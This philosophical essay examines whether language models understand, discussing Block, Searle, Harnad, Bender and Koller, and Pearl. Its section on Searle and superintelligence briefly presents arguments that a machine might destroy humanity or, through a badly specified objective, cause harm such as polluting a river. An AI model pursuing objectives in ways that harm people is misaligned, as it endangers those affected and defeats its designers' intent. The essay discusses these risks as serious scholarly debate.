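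Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. A child who has memorized separately that 7 × 8 and 8 × 7 are 56 knows two facts, but one who sees that the order never matters can forget nearly half the multiplication table and work it out from the rest. In a network, the evidence would be a compact mechanism that produces all the answers instead of a store of separate ones. On this scheme, Brahe had state-of-the-world understanding of Mars, while Kepler had principled understanding. Unlike Wei's ordinary understanding, principled understanding doesn't require a further explanation of why the rule holds.

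The tiers build on one another, but a model need not be on the same tier for every task. Beckmann and Queloz stress that sophisticated and crude mechanisms coexist in the same network. They therefore ask which mechanism handles a particular task rather than which tier language models as a class belong to.

### Consciousness

Mitchell and Krakauer use the example of a tickle. People know what the word means because they have bodies and have been tickled, whereas a language model that uses the word has never had the sensation. A modest conclusion is that nobody can fully understand certain experiences without having had them, which does not apply to arithmetic, chess or tax law. The full experience-based account goes further and holds that nothing can understand any subject without consciousness. If so, it is a category error to ask how well an unconscious machine understands.

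Test scores can't show whether a machine comprehends, because an unconscious machine might describe tickling very well. We would need evidence of consciousness, such as a close resemblance between the machine's processes and the brain processes that accompany conscious thought in people. But researchers disagree about which brain processes matter and whether a machine would need the same ones.

Consciousness also can't be enough for comprehension. A student who stares out of the window during a lecture on tax law is conscious but understands none of it. Requiring consciousness can therefore rule a machine out, but anyone who accepts that requirement still needs one of the other accounts to explain what a conscious being has to do to understand tax law.

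### Block's table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that converses by looking up its replies. A large team lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party's remarks all make sense. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the questioner replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It always has a sensible answer, even to "what if" questions, because the team thought of one in advance. Block concluded that, despite its good performance, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

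Nobody could build Block's machine. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 1,000 characters, or about 10¹⁴³¹, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these strings are gibberish, but Block counted only meaningful sentences and still arrived at about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

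Block credits all the cleverness to the people who wrote the list. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. But he accepts that a machine made by people could be intelligent. If engineers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems, he would credit the machine itself with what it did. It wouldn't have to work the way we do. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours, as long as they weren't looking everything up.

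*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not its inner processes. A defender of the ability-based account might therefore find fault with the machine's performance, for instance by pointing out that it has nothing to say once the hour is over. Block anticipated this and answered that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a conversation test that lasted five hundred years. Anyone who replies that our limits are different, because we die or get tired whereas the machine reaches the end of its table, is appealing to inner processes, and Block wanted his opponents to admit that those matter.

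In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott questions whether the machine is obviously mindless. He imagines that scientists have a program that models a human mind, and that a second program automatically converts it into a table of responses. No one wrote the responses, so the machine isn't repeating anyone's wit. McDermott argues that if we credit the original program with thoughts, we can't simply deny them to the table, which is the same program in a faster form. That makes Block's comparison with a toaster less convincing. But someone who accepts Freeborn's definition has a reason to treat the two differently, because the conversion replaced the original program's compact model with a list of results.

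McDermott's estimate of the table's size matters more for real systems. He estimates that an hour's typed conversation, with fairly generous rules, would take about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries, and he argues that nobody could shrink the table to a workable size without doing serious research in AI. A large language model has far fewer weights than that, so it can't be anything close to Block's machine. If it can talk sensibly about a huge range of subjects, it must be using something far more compact, though that might still include a good deal of memorized text and many shortcuts. Block's machine shows that good performance isn't the same as understanding, but good performance can still be strong evidence of it, since in practice nothing could perform that well by lookup alone.

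### A recited proof and a silent expert

A student has memorized the proof that there are infinitely many primes and can recite it perfectly. Multiplying the primes in any finite list together and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors are not on the list. When the teacher asks whether the new number is always prime, the student says yes. But 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. He also can't say what would go wrong if he forgot to add the 1.

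The student fails the ability test because a few questions are enough to show that he has memorized the words of the proof without a working model of how numbers divide or a grasp of why the argument works. If he had also memorized an answer to every possible follow-up question, he would pass the test and be equivalent to Block's machine. Block imagines a man with a photographic memory who carries on a brilliant philosophical conversation by reciting lines that philosophers wrote for him.

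A chess grandmaster may see at a glance that a move is right without being able to say how she knows. On the ability-based account she understands chess, because she plays well in thousands of new positions. Freeborn also counts her as understanding the game, because she recognizes its patterns and uses them to choose moves. He thinks most human understanding is tacit in this way, and says the same of a physicist who catches a ball without solving any equations. An explanatory account is harder to apply, because the answer depends on what grasping a reason requires. If she must be able to state the reason, she knows which move is best without understanding why. If it is enough that her brain uses a compact principle, as Beckmann and Queloz's definition of principled understanding suggests, she may understand why.

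| Case | Ability-based | Model-based | Explanatory | Experience-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's table machine | Yes, within its time limit | No | No, though it prints explanations | No, unless it is conscious |
| Student who recites the proof | No | No | No | Possible, but consciousness isn't enough |
| Expert who can't explain her skill | Yes | Yes | Only if she needn't state her reasons | Possible, but consciousness isn't enough |

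The ability-based and model-based accounts disagree only about the table machine, which nobody can build. They should often agree about systems that people can build, if the tests are broad enough. The expert is a more practical problem because a trained network may resemble her. It can be repeatedly right about new cases even though neither the network nor its developers can explain how.

### Understands what, and how well?

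Wei gives the example of a child who says the Earth goes round the Sun because the Sun's gravity keeps it there. In a classroom, most teachers would say she understands why. The same answer from a student in an astrophysics seminar wouldn't be good enough. The child understands just as much, but the standard is higher in the seminar.

The question "Does it understand?" leaves out most of what we need to know to answer it. A language model might apply a general rule of French grammar, recall memorized dates of battles, and know about tickling only from other people's descriptions. A single answer for all three would be misleading. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that science should look for different modes of understanding, each with its own strengths. Large statistical models might do best on problems that require vast amounts of recorded knowledge, and people on problems where data are scarce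 and causes are clear.

Some people reply that there is still a threshold, because in practice somebody has to decide. An examiner passes or fails a student even though knowledge comes in degrees, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham include a pass mark in their definition for machines. A pass mark is reasonable, but the examiner chooses it. A school might accept a mark of 0.7 for a homework helper, while a hospital would want a much higher one for a program that checks prescriptions.

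A stronger version is that having no understanding differs in kind from having a little. Even Freeborn's scale has a zero, where a system has memorized everything and compressed nothing. People who tie understanding to consciousness may say that a machine either has an inner life or doesn't, however clever it is. And a network in training sometimes switches quite suddenly from memorizing answers to using a compact rule, which looks like crossing a real boundary. But a network that has crossed it for addition may still be memorizing answers in history, so even a real boundary would have to be found again for each subject.

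## Whether a system of symbols can understand

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He said he understood English well, French less well, German less still and Chinese not at all. But he thought that computers, like his car, understood nothing, and that no improvement in their programs would change this. His argument, known as the Chinese Room, is the most famous of several that try to show that a machine can't get from symbols to what the symbols mean.

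### The Chinese Room

Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this isn't in the story, because it had a "script" of general information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understands the story, and that the way it works explains how people understand stories. Searle called this view "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", which uses computers as a tool for studying the mind.

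To refute strong AI, Searle imagines himself in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He can't read the characters, but he can tell them apart by their shapes, and he follows the rules to choose which ones to pass out in response to the third batch. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he passes out answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions in English about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about. By following the rules, he has done everything that a computer does when it runs such a program, so Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand the stories either.

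He later condensed the argument into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are formal, meaning that they deal with symbols only by their shape.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about a hamburger is about something.
3. Form is not sufficient for content.
4. Therefore, running a program is not by itself sufficient for having a mind.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If running a program were enough for a mind, then by premise 2 it would also be enough for content. But a program is only form, so form would be enough for content, which contradicts premise 3.

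Searle denied only that a thing could understand solely because it ran the right program. He regarded the brain as a machine, so he accepted that some machines can understand. He also allowed that Martians might think with a different chemistry, and he compared this to the question of whether anything other than chlorophyll can carry out photosynthesis.

Premise 1 is true of a program on paper. When the program runs, however, it is a physical process with physical effects, so critics say that a working computer is no more "formal" than a brain. Searle answers that the same program could run on a computer, on a system of water pipes or on a man with a pencil. If the program alone produces understanding, these physical differences can't matter. That is a fair answer to strong AI as he defined it, but a particular computer might still understand because of something besides its program, such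 as the way its symbols connect to the world. Few people reject premise 2, although Dennett thought that human thoughts got their content from evolution and learning and didn't have it originally. Most of the dispute is about premise 3, which Searle supports with the story of the room.

### The system, the robot and the simulated brain

In the systems reply, researchers at Berkeley argued that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the batches of symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

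Even if a man memorized the rules of Searle's Chinese room and still didn't understand Chinese, something inside him might. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console. The console's games work on the imitation and not on the laptop's own operating system, although the imitation is only the laptop at work. In the same way, the man might house a second mind whose thoughts he couldn't share. Searle considered this possibility and wrote that the part of the man that knows English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But that describes what the man knows about the symbols, and Searle's opponents' point was that there might be other knowledge in him besides the man's own.

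Searle made a stronger point when he asked why anyone should believe in the second mind. The only evidence for it is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is what's in dispute. He added that if every system that turns inputs into outputs counts as understanding, then his stomach understands too. On a model-based account of comprehension, the stomach doesn't understand because it contains no model of anything. The room's rules might well contain a model of restaurants, and if they do, there is a reason besides the good answers to credit the system with understanding. This shows only that the room might understand, so the systems reply stops Searle's story from proving premise 3 but doesn't prove the premise false.

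The story also encourages us to picture a clerk with a fairly modest rulebook. Suppose the program is a language model that has 100 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. The man would have to do at least 100 billion multiplications per token. At one a second, without sleep, he would need about 3,200 years to produce a token, and our intuitions about what is or isn't happening in such a process are probably unreliable. Searle could reply that meaningless steps never add up to meaning, but he would then need to explain why the brain is different, since each step in a brain is just one cell affecting another.

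The robot reply, which came from Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle pointed out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that symbol manipulation isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and sees only more symbols. His first point is correct, but it counts only against strong AI, not against the possibility of machines that understand. His second point has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, because a cell in the visual part of the brain doesn't know that it is helping someone see either.

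The brain-simulator reply is the most awkward for Searle. Suppose the program simulates every nerve cell in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she answers the questions. If the machine doesn't understand Chinese, it is hard to see how she can. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each connection in her brain. This system gives the right answers, but he thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of nerve firing but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

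Searle couldn't say which features of the brain give it this power. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence*, a 2017 post on the blog New Savanna, quotes a later passage in which he compares the brain to the heart. A computer model of a heart doesn't pump blood, but an artificial heart does, even without muscle tissue. He wrote that engineers could perhaps build an artificial brain from some other material too, but it would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, not just model them. The comparison supports his argument only if understanding is like pumping. Simulating some other activities does perform them. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds numbers, and a program that simulates a chess player can beat you at chess. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like pumping or more like adding, and the story of the room can't settle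 that.

### Symbol grounding

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad drew a narrower problem from Searle's story. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more Chinese words to look up, so the learner could find out a great deal about which characters go together, but never what any of them stands for. The symbol-grounding problem, as Harnad called it, is how symbols inside a system can mean something in themselves, and not just to the people who read them.

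In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière explain how Harnad's problem differs from Searle's. Harnad asked about meaning, regardless of whether the system understands anything. He worried only about the kind of AI that dominated before neural networks, in which programmers wrote the symbols and rules by hand. He also thought the problem could be solved by using a neural network to connect the symbols to perception.

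A language model is a neural network, but that doesn't automatically solve Harnad's problem. Training gives similar vectors, or lists of numbers, to tokens that occur in similar contexts. Unlike the characters in a dictionary, the vectors aren't arbitrary, because "cat" ends up nearer to "dog" than to "tax". But the contexts are also text, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models face a new version of the problem.

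### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave this worry its best-known form in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). NLU stands for natural language understanding. They define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

where *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* the set of communicative intents, which are the things people use expressions to get across. "Open the window!" is an expression, and the wish that the listener open a certain window is an intent. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Most intents concern something outside language, such as a window.

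Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is so good at finding statistical patterns that it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It can manage small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say such things, and A takes this as a sensible reply. Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

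Bender and Koller's argument assumes that the learner gets only form (the marks or sounds of language) and is trained only to predict strings of it. Nothing in the data pairs an expression with an object, a picture, an action or any other evidence of what the speaker meant. More text makes no difference, and neither do photographs if nothing links them to the text. Bender and Koller also imagine a model that has seen all the Java code on GitHub but never the result of running any, and they say we can't expect it to execute a program. They exempt models that have had further training on questions with labelled answers. They also concede that real Java code contains some grounding, because programmers write tests that state which output a given input should produce, but they think a learner could use these tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognize them.

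Bender and Koller make two claims. The first is a prediction that a system that learns only from form will eventually fail a sensitive enough test. They reasoned that people constantly say new things, so a learner without meaning would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That was a mistake, because a model that generalizes doesn't need to store each reply. Current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, and about much harder things. This shows that text contains far more usable information about the world than the octopus story suggests, though it doesn't strictly refute the story, since the octopus heard only two people chatting, whereas the internet is full of advice about bears.

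Their second claim is that a system trained on form alone can't learn meaning, however well it performs. No test score can refute this. They protected the claim further by writing that if a program learned from separate texts in two languages to translate accurately between them, one might conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. In 2021 Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots". Van Duijn and colleagues explain the phrase as meaning that the models join linguistic forms together by probability, without any reference to meaning. People often use the phrase to suggest that the models can't do much, but its literal meaning doesn't rule out a model that outperforms everyone.

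### After text-only training

Hardly any leading model now learns from text alone, as the octopus did. Developers also train models on pictures paired with captions, whereas the photographs in Bender and Koller's example were not paired with text. Human ratings give the models some information about what users intended, and reinforcement learning on tasks adds information about the results of actions. Bender and Koller say that a model could learn meaning from such additions, to the extent that the data reflect what people are trying to communicate. Their argument therefore implies little about a model trained in all these ways, except that text alone didn't teach it meaning.

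Interaction may matter more than pictures in learning a language. Bender and Koller cite a study that mentions Dutch children who chose to watch German television and didn't learn German, although television supplies both words and pictures. In another study, infants from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when a Mandarin speaker played with them, but not when they watched Mandarin television. Children seem to learn words best when they and an adult are paying attention to the same thing and both know it.

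An agent built on a language model has some interaction of this kind. In van Duijn and colleagues' example, an agent that deletes a file can't open it afterwards, so the world corrects its use of the words "delete" and "file". But they note that the feedback mostly reaches the model as more text, and affects the weights only if developers later train on it. They add that the agent can't hurt itself or die, so nothing is at stake for it. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether acting in the world changes how a model represents the meanings of words.

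None of this affects Searle's argument. He addressed the addition of cameras and arms in 1980, and he would say that an image reaches a language model as just another set of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière partly agree with him. They argue that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding. A model that learns which pictures go with which captions has learned a correlation between two sorts of data, and it takes a further argument to show that either sort is about anything.

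### Where a model's meanings might come from

One answer to the sceptics is that symbols do not need a direct link to things. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2022 paper in which Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen justice, a prime number or a quark. We understand "prime number" because we know how it relates to "divide", "factor" and "whole number", and a model can learn those relations from text.

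Relations between symbols don't seem to be enough to settle what the symbols are about. Suppose you know only that Ard is "norp of" Bel, that Bel is norp of Cas, and that Ard is therefore norp of Cas. These might be towns, with "norp of" meaning "north of", or soldiers, with it meaning "senior to". More sentences would rule out some interpretations, and a library of them would rule out nearly all, but a sceptic can insist that something outside the text is still needed to connect the symbols to the world.

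Connecting words to the world may not take much. Van Duijn and colleagues report an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who described a grid to GPT-3 in text and gave it a few examples of direction words. The model could then use direction words that the examples had not included. It could still do so when the researchers rotated the whole grid, but not when they assigned the words to directions at random. The model had apparently learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to apply the whole set to a new space. Because the grid was itself made of text, the experiment shows how structure can transfer, but not how words first become connected to the world.

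A different problem arises if a model's concept plays only part of the role it should. Van Duijn and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mancoridis and colleagues on "Potemkin understanding," named after the villages that supposedly had façades but no houses. A model could correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme and then fail to produce one, in a way that no person who could give the definition would. If meaning consists in the connections among concepts, the connection between definition and use must count too, so such a model's concept of a rhyme scheme is defective even though it can define the term correctly.

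Another reply is that speakers can borrow reference from one another. We can talk about the Andromeda galaxy or the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having encountered either, because we belong to a community in which those names have a history. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model may inherit reference in much the same way, since its training text comes from that community. But on the usual theory of names, a person who picks up a name must also intend to use it for whatever others used it for, which is why a parrot that repeats "Peano" isn't talking about Peano. It is hardly easier to decide whether a model intends anything than whether it means anything.

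### Meaning from a history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model needs referential grounding, a connection between an internal state and the thing in the world that the state represents. They explain this connection with a theory of biological functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts exist today as a result of the pumping they did in the past. Similarly, a state in an animal's brain may have the function of indicating food if such states helped the animal's ancestors survive by doing so.

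Training also keeps some internal states and changes others according to their effects. Beckmann and Queloz explain that this matters for meaning because a state can be wrong only if it has the function of representing something, not if it merely tends to occur when the text concerns that thing. For example, a state whose function is to represent the Golden Gate Bridge is wrong when the Brooklyn Bridge activates it. They also cite papers by Yetman (2025) and Williams (2026), which require both that the model use the state and that this use explain why the model succeeds.

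What the training selected for matters. Suppose many websites claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A model trained only to predict text does well if it repeats the claim. If people who check the facts then rate its answers, it does well only if it denies the claim, so the states behind its answer persist because they fit the facts about the wall. This is roughly why Coelho Mollo and Millière give so much weight to training on human feedback, although *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that they think some models achieve grounding in limited domains without it. By the same reasoning, feedback from careless raters who believe the myth would not ground the model's answers. When a model writes code, a test that runs the code should be better than either kind of rater, because nobody's opinion affects the result.

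Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, disagrees about the role of feedback. He thinks it mainly adjusts a model's output and leaves its internal representations much as they were, and he points out that earlier GPT models handled meaning in a similar way without feedback. Defenders of the selection theory can reply that an old structure may acquire a new function, as feathers that first kept animals warm later helped them fly. But it would be surprising if a model's words came to refer to the world only in the last and smallest part of its training. More strangely, the theory implies that if a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained model, the copy would give the same answers but represent nothing, because it had no history.

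Searle would have rejected the theory at its first step. In the 1995 passage that Language Log reprints, Dennett attributes to him the view that only things made by conscious designers have real functions, so an aeroplane's wings are really for flying but an eagle's are not. Most biologists would find that hard to accept. If natural selection can give an eagle's wing a function without a designer, it is not obvious why training can't do the same for a state in a network.

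Even if the theory is right, it doesn't show that language models understand. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that grounded states may be an important step towards understanding but are probably not enough for it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what we gain from successful grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. One gain is an answer to Harnad. If some of a model's states refer to things, nobody can argue that the model fails to understand merely because its symbols have no connection to the world. A sceptic would have to name something else it lacks, such as consciousness or a grasp of causes.

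### Searle on superintelligence

In October 2014 Searle reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy us. The review, "What Your Computer Can't Know", appeared in The New York Review of Books and applied Searle's old argument about understanding to this danger. When a person adds 2 and 2, Searle wrote, the calculation takes place whatever anyone else thinks about it. A pocket calculator only undergoes electrical changes, which count as addition because people interpret them that way. He called such things observer relative. A computer's intelligence consists of its computations, he argued, so it too exists only relative to us.

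*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Searle's conclusion that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He argued that real malice requires consciousness, which computers lack, so they won't set out on their own to kill us, though a person could program robots to kill. He also held that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, hadn't literally played chess, because it wasn't conscious of playing.

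In a letter to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had discussed in the same review, attacked the division between what is observer relative and what is not. He used food as an example. Whether a substance is food depends on the animal eating it as well as on the substance, but it isn't a matter of opinion, and sand is never food. Computation may be similar. People decide what the digits on a calculator stand for, but the wiring then determines whether 6 × 7 comes out as 42. Searle replied that all information depends on conscious minds, which either contain it or can interpret it.

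Even if Searle is right about this, it doesn't follow that we are safe. In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström uses Searle's concession that a program might reproduce the complete outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a program would contain structures that function as beliefs and desires, which Häggström calls z-beliefs and z-desires (*z* for "zombie"). A chess program that adjusts itself by playing many games may come to favour positions with both its rooks on the c-file, although no programmer told it to. Even if this preference is only a z-desire, the program still moves its rooks there. Likewise, a superintelligent machine with a z-desire to remove humanity would be as dangerous as one with a real desire to do so.

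MIRI adds that Bostrom's argument never relied on malice. He worried about a system that is very good at finding ways to achieve an objective that its designers specified badly. His definition of superintelligence leaves consciousness open, and in a footnote he calls the question of "true intentionality" irrelevant to his concerns, although he thinks a machine could have it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, explains that if an objective mentions only some of the things a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extremes. A machine that has to maximize a factory's output, for instance, might pollute a river if the objective doesn't include the river. Software can cause harm without hatred. In 2012, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in forty-five minutes.

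A machine's usefulness also doesn't depend on whether it understands. Searle admitted that nobody cares whether a computer is conscious if it can fly an aeroplane. A drug that cures a disease works equally well whether or not the machine that designed it understood chemistry.

Searle's conclusions, in 1980 and in 2014, are therefore only about comprehension and consciousness. The Chinese Room assumes perfect performance from the start, so it can't put a limit on performance. Harnad's problem, as he posed it, doesn't set a limit either, and nor does the claim that form can't teach meaning. Bender and Koller's prediction is the exception, because a learner that is bound to fail certain tasks could never become superintelligent. But they made it about learners trained only on text, and developers no longer build their best systems that way. A critic could still argue that only a conscious being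 can plan or do science really well, which MIRI doesn't rule out. Searle's argument doesn't support that claim, though, because the claim is about what machines can do.

Consciousness could matter a great deal in other ways. MIRI compares the question to asking whether bears are conscious. We can predict what a bear will do and keep out of its way without knowing the answer, but if bears are conscious, we have a reason to care how we treat them.

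## Whether fitting data can lead to causes and explanations

Unlike Searle's argument, one from the computer scientist Judea Pearl limits what a machine can do. Pearl argued that a system that only fits data learns which things go together, and that this alone never reveals what causes what. If he is right, such a system can't comprehend why most things happen. It would also be unlikely to become superintelligent, because it couldn't reliably predict the results of doing something nobody has tried.

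### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels. The first is association, which concerns what seeing one thing tells us about another, such as how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy floss. A shop can calculate this conditional probability, P(*y* | *x*), from its sales records.

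The second level is intervention, which covers questions such as what will happen to sales if the shop doubles the price. Pearl writes this as P(*y* | do(*x*)), where "do" means that somebody sets *x* from outside. Old records may include weeks with high prices, but if the shop raised its prices in those weeks because demand was strong, the records would be a poor guide to what happens if it raises prices now.

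The third level is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened if something had been different. Joe left college after two years and earns a certain salary. What would he earn if he had finished? Pearl writes such questions as P(*y*<sub>*x*</sub> | *x*′, *y*′), the probability that *y* would have happened if *x* had, given that *x*′ and *y*′ actually happened.

To answer a question at one level, a system needs information from that level or a higher one. Pearl concluded that a system that optimizes some property of the observed data, without reference to anything outside them, remains at the first level whatever its objective function and however well it does. He thought machines could reason about causes. He had spent decades working out the mathematics for it, and he wanted engineers to give their machines causal models.

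### Two treatments for kidney stones

The standard example of the gap between the first two levels compares two treatments in 700 patients:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 cured (93%) | 234 of 270 cured (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 cured (73%) | 55 of 80 cured (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 cured (78%) | 289 of 350 cured (83%) |

Treatment A does better than treatment B with both small stones and large ones, yet B does better overall because doctors gave A mainly to patients with large stones, which are harder to cure. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

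If we only want to guess whether a patient who received B recovered, 83% is the right figure. To choose a treatment for the next patient, we need to know what each would do if everybody received it. When a third factor *z* affects both the treatment and the outcome, and nothing else does, Pearl's formula is

$$P(y \mid \text{do}(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z).$$

Here *z* is the size of the stone. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones, so the cure rates are

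$$\text{A: } 0.931 \times 0.51 + 0.730 \times 0.49 \approx 0.83$$

$$\text{B: } 0.867 \times 0.51 + 0.688 \times 0.49 \approx 0.78.$$

A is the better treatment after all. But the table doesn't show that we should make this adjustment. Suppose the two rows showed patients' blood pressure after treatment instead of stone size, and the treatments worked partly by changing blood pressure. The adjustment would then remove part of the treatments' effect. If doctors had also assigned the treatments at random, the overall rates would be the right ones to compare, and B would be better. The numbers are the same in both cases, so a learner that has only the numbers can't tell which treatment to recommend. It also has to know that stone size influences the choice of treatment and not the other way round.

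The third level is harder still. Suppose a patient with a large stone received B and wasn't cured. Would A have cured him? Even if stone size is the only thing we need to adjust for, we can't tell from the table. Among patients with large stones, A fails 27% and B fails 31%. If B would fail every patient A fails, A would have cured only about 14% of B's failures. If no patient would be failed by both treatments, A would have cured all of B's failures. A larger trial would make the two failure rates more precise but wouldn't show how much the two groups overlap, because nobody can give the same patient both treatments for the same stone and compare the results. Narrowing the range takes some knowledge of how the treatments work.

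### Where explanations come from

The physicist David Deutsch has a related doubt. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that scientific theories are "bold conjectures", in the words of the introduction to Deutsch (2019), *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. Scientists can test these conjectures against evidence but don't derive them from it. On this view, a good explanation is also hard to vary, meaning that one can't change its details without spoiling it. For example, the tilt of the Earth's axis explains why Europe has winter while Australia has summer. Changing the tilt would change the seasons that the explanation predicts, whereas a myth that attributes winter to a goddess's sadness could just as easily attribute it to her anger.

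*Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) uses this idea to divide human learning between two brain systems. One works somewhat like deep learning and probably handles most perception and movement. The other is creative and produces explanations that are hard to vary. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence requires a copy of the creative system.

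Deutsch thinks artificial intelligence is possible in principle, although he denies that any mind could understand things that humans never could. According to the subtitle of his essay *Creative blocks*, the laws of physics imply that it must be possible. He thinks the obstacle is that nobody can specify what makes human brains special in the way that programmers specify a program's other functions. This is a strong objection to writing a mind by hand, but a weaker one to learning algorithms, because their designers don't specify what the network learns.

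The computer scientist Erik Larson argues that the missing ability is abduction, which is inference from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. Using induction on the kidney-stone table, we would conclude that the next 700 patients will probably fare much like the last. Using abduction, we would start from the odd reversal in the bottom row and hypothesize that doctors may have been giving A to the harder cases. In *The End of Science?*, a chapter of his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Larson argues that learning systems perform only induction. He says that because induction is provably distinct from abduction, there is no way to get from one to the other. He concludes that general intelligence would need a type of inference that is "currently not programmable".

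A process that performs only one kind of inference may still build a system that performs another, so the difference between the two kinds doesn't show that training can't produce abduction. Natural selection makes no inferences, but it produced people, who make every kind. A network that has to predict the last chapter of a detective story would do better if it could work out who committed the crime, so training rewards abduction wherever the text depends on it. Experiments would have to show whether training actually produces this ability.

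Popper thought that knowledge grows by conjecture and refutation, much as species evolve. Deutsch's account therefore suggests using evolutionary search, which is a simple version of the same process. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* points out that a program can't evolve an explanation of dark matter unless it can tell, at each step, which candidates are getting closer. A language model could propose the candidates, but the program would still need a way to judge them. A proof assistant can check a proof in moments, but testing a theory of dark matter may mean waiting years for a telescope.

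Krenn and Champion (2026) argue in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that technical advances alone won't produce machines that do science by themselves. They say we first need to understand how the best scientists work, including why they are creative and curious. That knowledge would surely help, but it can't be necessary if Dennett was right that a blind process can make something without anyone knowing how.

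### Learning from other people's experiments

Pearl partly changed his mind when ChatGPT appeared. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had to reconsider his proof because he hadn't allowed for text that contains causal information. He had described to ChatGPT a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner on the captain's signal, and asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held his fire. After some prompting, it answered that the prisoner would still be dead, because the second soldier would have shot him.

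Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He said it would have to start from scratch if he gave it a problem that had the same structure but was about inoculations. According to a summary of a later conversation, *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, he called the output of language models a "salad of rumors". On this view, the models repeat causal conclusions that people have already reached.

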